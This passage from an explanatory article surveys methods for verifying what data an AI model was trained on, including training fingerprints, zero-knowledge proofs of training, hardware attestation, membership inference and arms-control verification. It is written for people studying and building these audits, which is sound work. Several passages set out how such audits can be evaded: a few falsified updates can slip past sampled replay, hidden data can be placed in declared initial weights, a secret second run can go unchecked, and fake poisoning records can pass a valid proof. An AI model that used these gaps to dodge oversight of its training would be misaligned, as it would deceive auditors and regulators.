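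It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the training data doesn't exist in advance. This is a bigger gap now than in 2023, because leading developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

### A fingerprint at every update

Newer systems record more of the run. *OVIG* (2026) fixes the initial model, dataset, seeds and data order before training, so that a committee can prepare to replay the steps. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records a fingerprint of the weights at every update by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashing the product. Altering only a few weights still changes the fingerprint, and changes to many weights are easier to detect in a replay. The system replays a random 1% of the updates. It also hashes every batch, so a verifier can check whether the run included a particular text.

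Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system almost always detected added, removed and swapped data in the amounts that other research has found sufficient for poisoning.

In these tests, the attacker spread the altered data evenly over the training run. If a verifier can detect a false update only by replaying it, replaying 1% of all updates gives about a 95% chance of catching an attacker who alters 300 of them, but only about a 10% chance of catching one who alters ten.

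The guarantee also requires trust in the program that signs the records, which runs in obfuscated form on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour or extract its code, and they describe this as an engineering assumption. It may be reasonable for a leaderboard of academic training runs, their main application, but a state with a lot to gain could put far more effort into breaking the program.

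### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

To replay the bank's training, the auditor has to see its customers' records. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this, because it convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, defined what such a proof has to guarantee for training, where it should hide both the data and the weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) outlines one version:

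1. The trainer publishes a commitment to the dataset and the initial weights. A commitment is a short fingerprint, such as a Merkle root, that prevents later changes.
2. It draws each batch by a rule that the verifier can check.
3. For each step, it proves that the batch comes from the committed data and that it computed the update correctly, within approved approximations. The proof includes hashes of the state before and after the step, which link it to its neighbours.
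4. It combines the proofs of all the steps into one short proof.

Step 3 turns the computation into equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime. Most of the work in a neural network consists of long sums, and many systems prove these with the sumcheck protocol. Suppose the trainer claims that

g(0,0) + g(0,1) + g(1,0) + g(1,1) = v

for a polynomial g. It sends the verifier the polynomial p(x) = g(x,0) + g(x,1). The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = v, picks a random number r, and asks for a proof that g(r,0) + g(r,1) = p(r). This claim has half as many terms.

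If v is wrong, the trainer has to send a wrong polynomial p to pass the check. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so p(r) will almost certainly be wrong too. After enough rounds, the claim is about a single value of g, which the verifier can check against the commitments. A sum with a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

The proof is slow to produce but takes very little time to check. The table combines figures from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), Liu and Sharma, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The earliest system in the table is *zkDL* (2023). LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged.

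| System | What it proves | Model size | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Training updates | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second per update |
| Kaizen | Training updates | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes per update |
| VeriDP | Differentially private updates | Up to 11.2 million parameters | 0.34–8.5 seconds per example |
| VeriLoRA | LoRA fine-tuning updates | 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds per update |
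| VFT | LoRA fine-tuning updates | Not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds per update |

The systems use different hardware and settings, so the times aren't directly comparable. VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long to prove an update as the update itself takes. At that rate, a run of 1,000 updates that takes a few minutes would need 34 to 69 hours of proving on one graphics processor. Memory is another limit. Proving one update of a model with 7 billion parameters allocates about 2.9 terabytes in total, which fits on an 80-gigabyte processor only because the system handles one layer at a time.

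A LoRA proof also starts from a finished model, so it can show which data went into the add-on but not which data the original developer used.

These systems also replace the floating-point arithmetic of ordinary training with integer or fixed-point arithmetic, so they don't prove that a graphics processor carried out a particular floating-point computation. They hide the data and weights but usually reveal the training procedure, which *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes is often a trade secret.

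Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that would remove these restrictions and work for the largest models. During training, the developer would publish Merkle roots of intermediate results, while devices on the network independently recorded the traffic between computers. An auditor would later pick steps and entries of the results at random, and the developer would prove that those entries were correct in the original floating-point arithmetic, without revealing the model's architecture. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that also relies on network taps and random samples, but would use isolated computers to evaluate the evidence and keep zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback.

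Checking a random sample of entries makes the proofs practical to compute, but it can miss deviations that affect few entries. With 4,605 random entries, the auditor would almost certainly detect an error that affected 1% of all entries, but would have a 99.5% chance of missing an error in one entry out of a million.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add about 2–10% to the training cost of a model with 405 billion parameters, and that a proof of concept would take about three years. Nobody has built the complete system, and the researchers list thirteen open problems. They consider the riskiest to be proving the backward pass for a network with at least a million parameters, which they say has never been done. They also report that VeriLoRA does this for 13 billion parameters, so they presumably mean that nobody has done it in floating-point arithmetic. The design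 doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

In *zkLLMPoT*, the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model scores on them. This avoids proving every training update, so the proving time doesn't depend on how long training lasted. For models with 13 billion parameters, the operations the prototype covers took 131 seconds to prove. Liang and colleagues call this a proof of training, but it doesn't show which data the developer used.

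### Attestation by trusted hardware

Hardware can provide the evidence with much less computation. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that protects a program from everyone, including the machine's owner. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation, in which the processor signs a measurement of the software it loads and anyone can trace the signature to the manufacturer. NVIDIA has extended the protection to its graphics processors and the connections between them.

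The bank could prove the origin of its weights by running a public training program in such an environment. The program would hash the data as it read them, train the network, and sign a statement containing the hashes of the data and the final weights. The auditor wouldn't have to see the data or the weights themselves. But the attestation shows only which program ran, so somebody still has to check that the program does what the bank claims.

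Older hardware offers this protection only on the main processor, which is often too slow for a complete training run. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) therefore runs the heavy gradient computations on an ordinary graphics processor and uses the trusted processor to recompute a random sample of them. Large training runs use so many chips that a report from one chip may not give auditors enough information, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025).

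The auditor also has to trust the manufacturer. A bank's regulator may accept that, but two rival states may not, since only a few companies make these chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and deploy.

### Evidence from the finished model

An author who suspects that a company trained a model on her novel usually has no training record or attestation. She can still try to determine whether the novel was in the training data by using membership inference, which requires only the model. This typically involves checking whether the model's loss on the text is unusually low.

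The result is statistical, and its value depends on the false-positive rate, the share of unused texts that the test wrongly flags. Suppose a newspaper tests 10,000 articles, of which the company used 100. If the test detects half of the used articles and has a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags 50 used articles and 99 unused ones.

The dispute is about whether an outsider can know the test's false-positive rate. One way to estimate it is to run the test on texts that can't have been in the training data, such as articles published after training ended. But these mention new people and events, so the model may predict them badly just because they are new. The test may then be separating old articles from new ones, not training data from unused text, and its false-positive rate on unused old articles could be much higher than the estimate. The ideal comparison would be with the same model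 trained without the disputed text, but only the company can produce that model.

An author can get around this by writing 100 versions of a paragraph, publishing one at random and keeping the others secret. A model that never saw the paragraph has only a 1% chance of predicting the published version better than the other 99. This doesn't help with a novel that is already in print. If the company cooperates, another option is Choi and colleagues' protocol, in which the seed determines which examples the trainer has to hold out. The verifier then gets a random sample of unused texts of the same kind as the training data.

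With the method of Liang and colleagues, the author could get a reliable value for the loss without access to the weights. The company would commit to its model, receive the text and prove the model's loss on it. But this wouldn't settle how low the loss has to be to count as evidence that the model was trained on the text.

### Whether anything else went in

A developer that admits to using a dataset may still hide that it used another. Showing that the run included D is therefore a different task from showing that it included nothing else, and few of these methods can do both:

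| Method | Does it show that the run used D? | Does it show that the run used nothing else? | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Statistically, for individual texts | No | The estimated false-positive rate |
| Proof of learning | For the replayed segments | For the replayed segments | That nobody can forge data within the tolerance |
| Proof-of-Training-Data | Statistically, for most of D | Only if additions are large or widespread | That nobody can fool the statistical tests |
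| Training Witnesses | Yes, with high probability | Yes, unless very few updates are false | The signing program |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every update | Yes | Yes | Cryptographic assumptions |
| Attested hardware | Yes | Yes, if the whole run is inside | The manufacturer and the training program |

A "yes" in the third column also requires initial weights that contain no information from other data, for instance because a public random seed determines them. Otherwise the developer could train on hidden data first and declare the resulting weights as the starting point.

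None of these methods can show that the developer trained no other model. A state checking an arms-control agreement needs to know this, because the other side could present one compliant run and conduct another in secret. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) proposes a way to verify that a data centre isn't training a frontier model. The paper argues that workloads that answer users' requests naturally have a property that frontier training can't have, and its method relies on this difference.

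Hidden data can also enter indirectly. If another model generated part of D, a proof can confirm that the bank trained on those texts, but not which data the other model was trained on.

A complete proof of origin would still help the customer who distrusts the bank. It would establish which data the bank used, so a certificate that her record doesn't affect a decision would apply to the network the bank actually trained.

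But the proof doesn't show that the data were harmless. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, the auditor can require the developer to prove that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of the data. ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), lets auditors request other computations after the developer has committed to its data and weights. Both approaches detect only the problems that the auditor thinks to check for. If an attacker added fifty convincing fake repayment records to the bank's files before training, a valid proof of origin would confirm that the network was trained on those records without revealing that they were fake.
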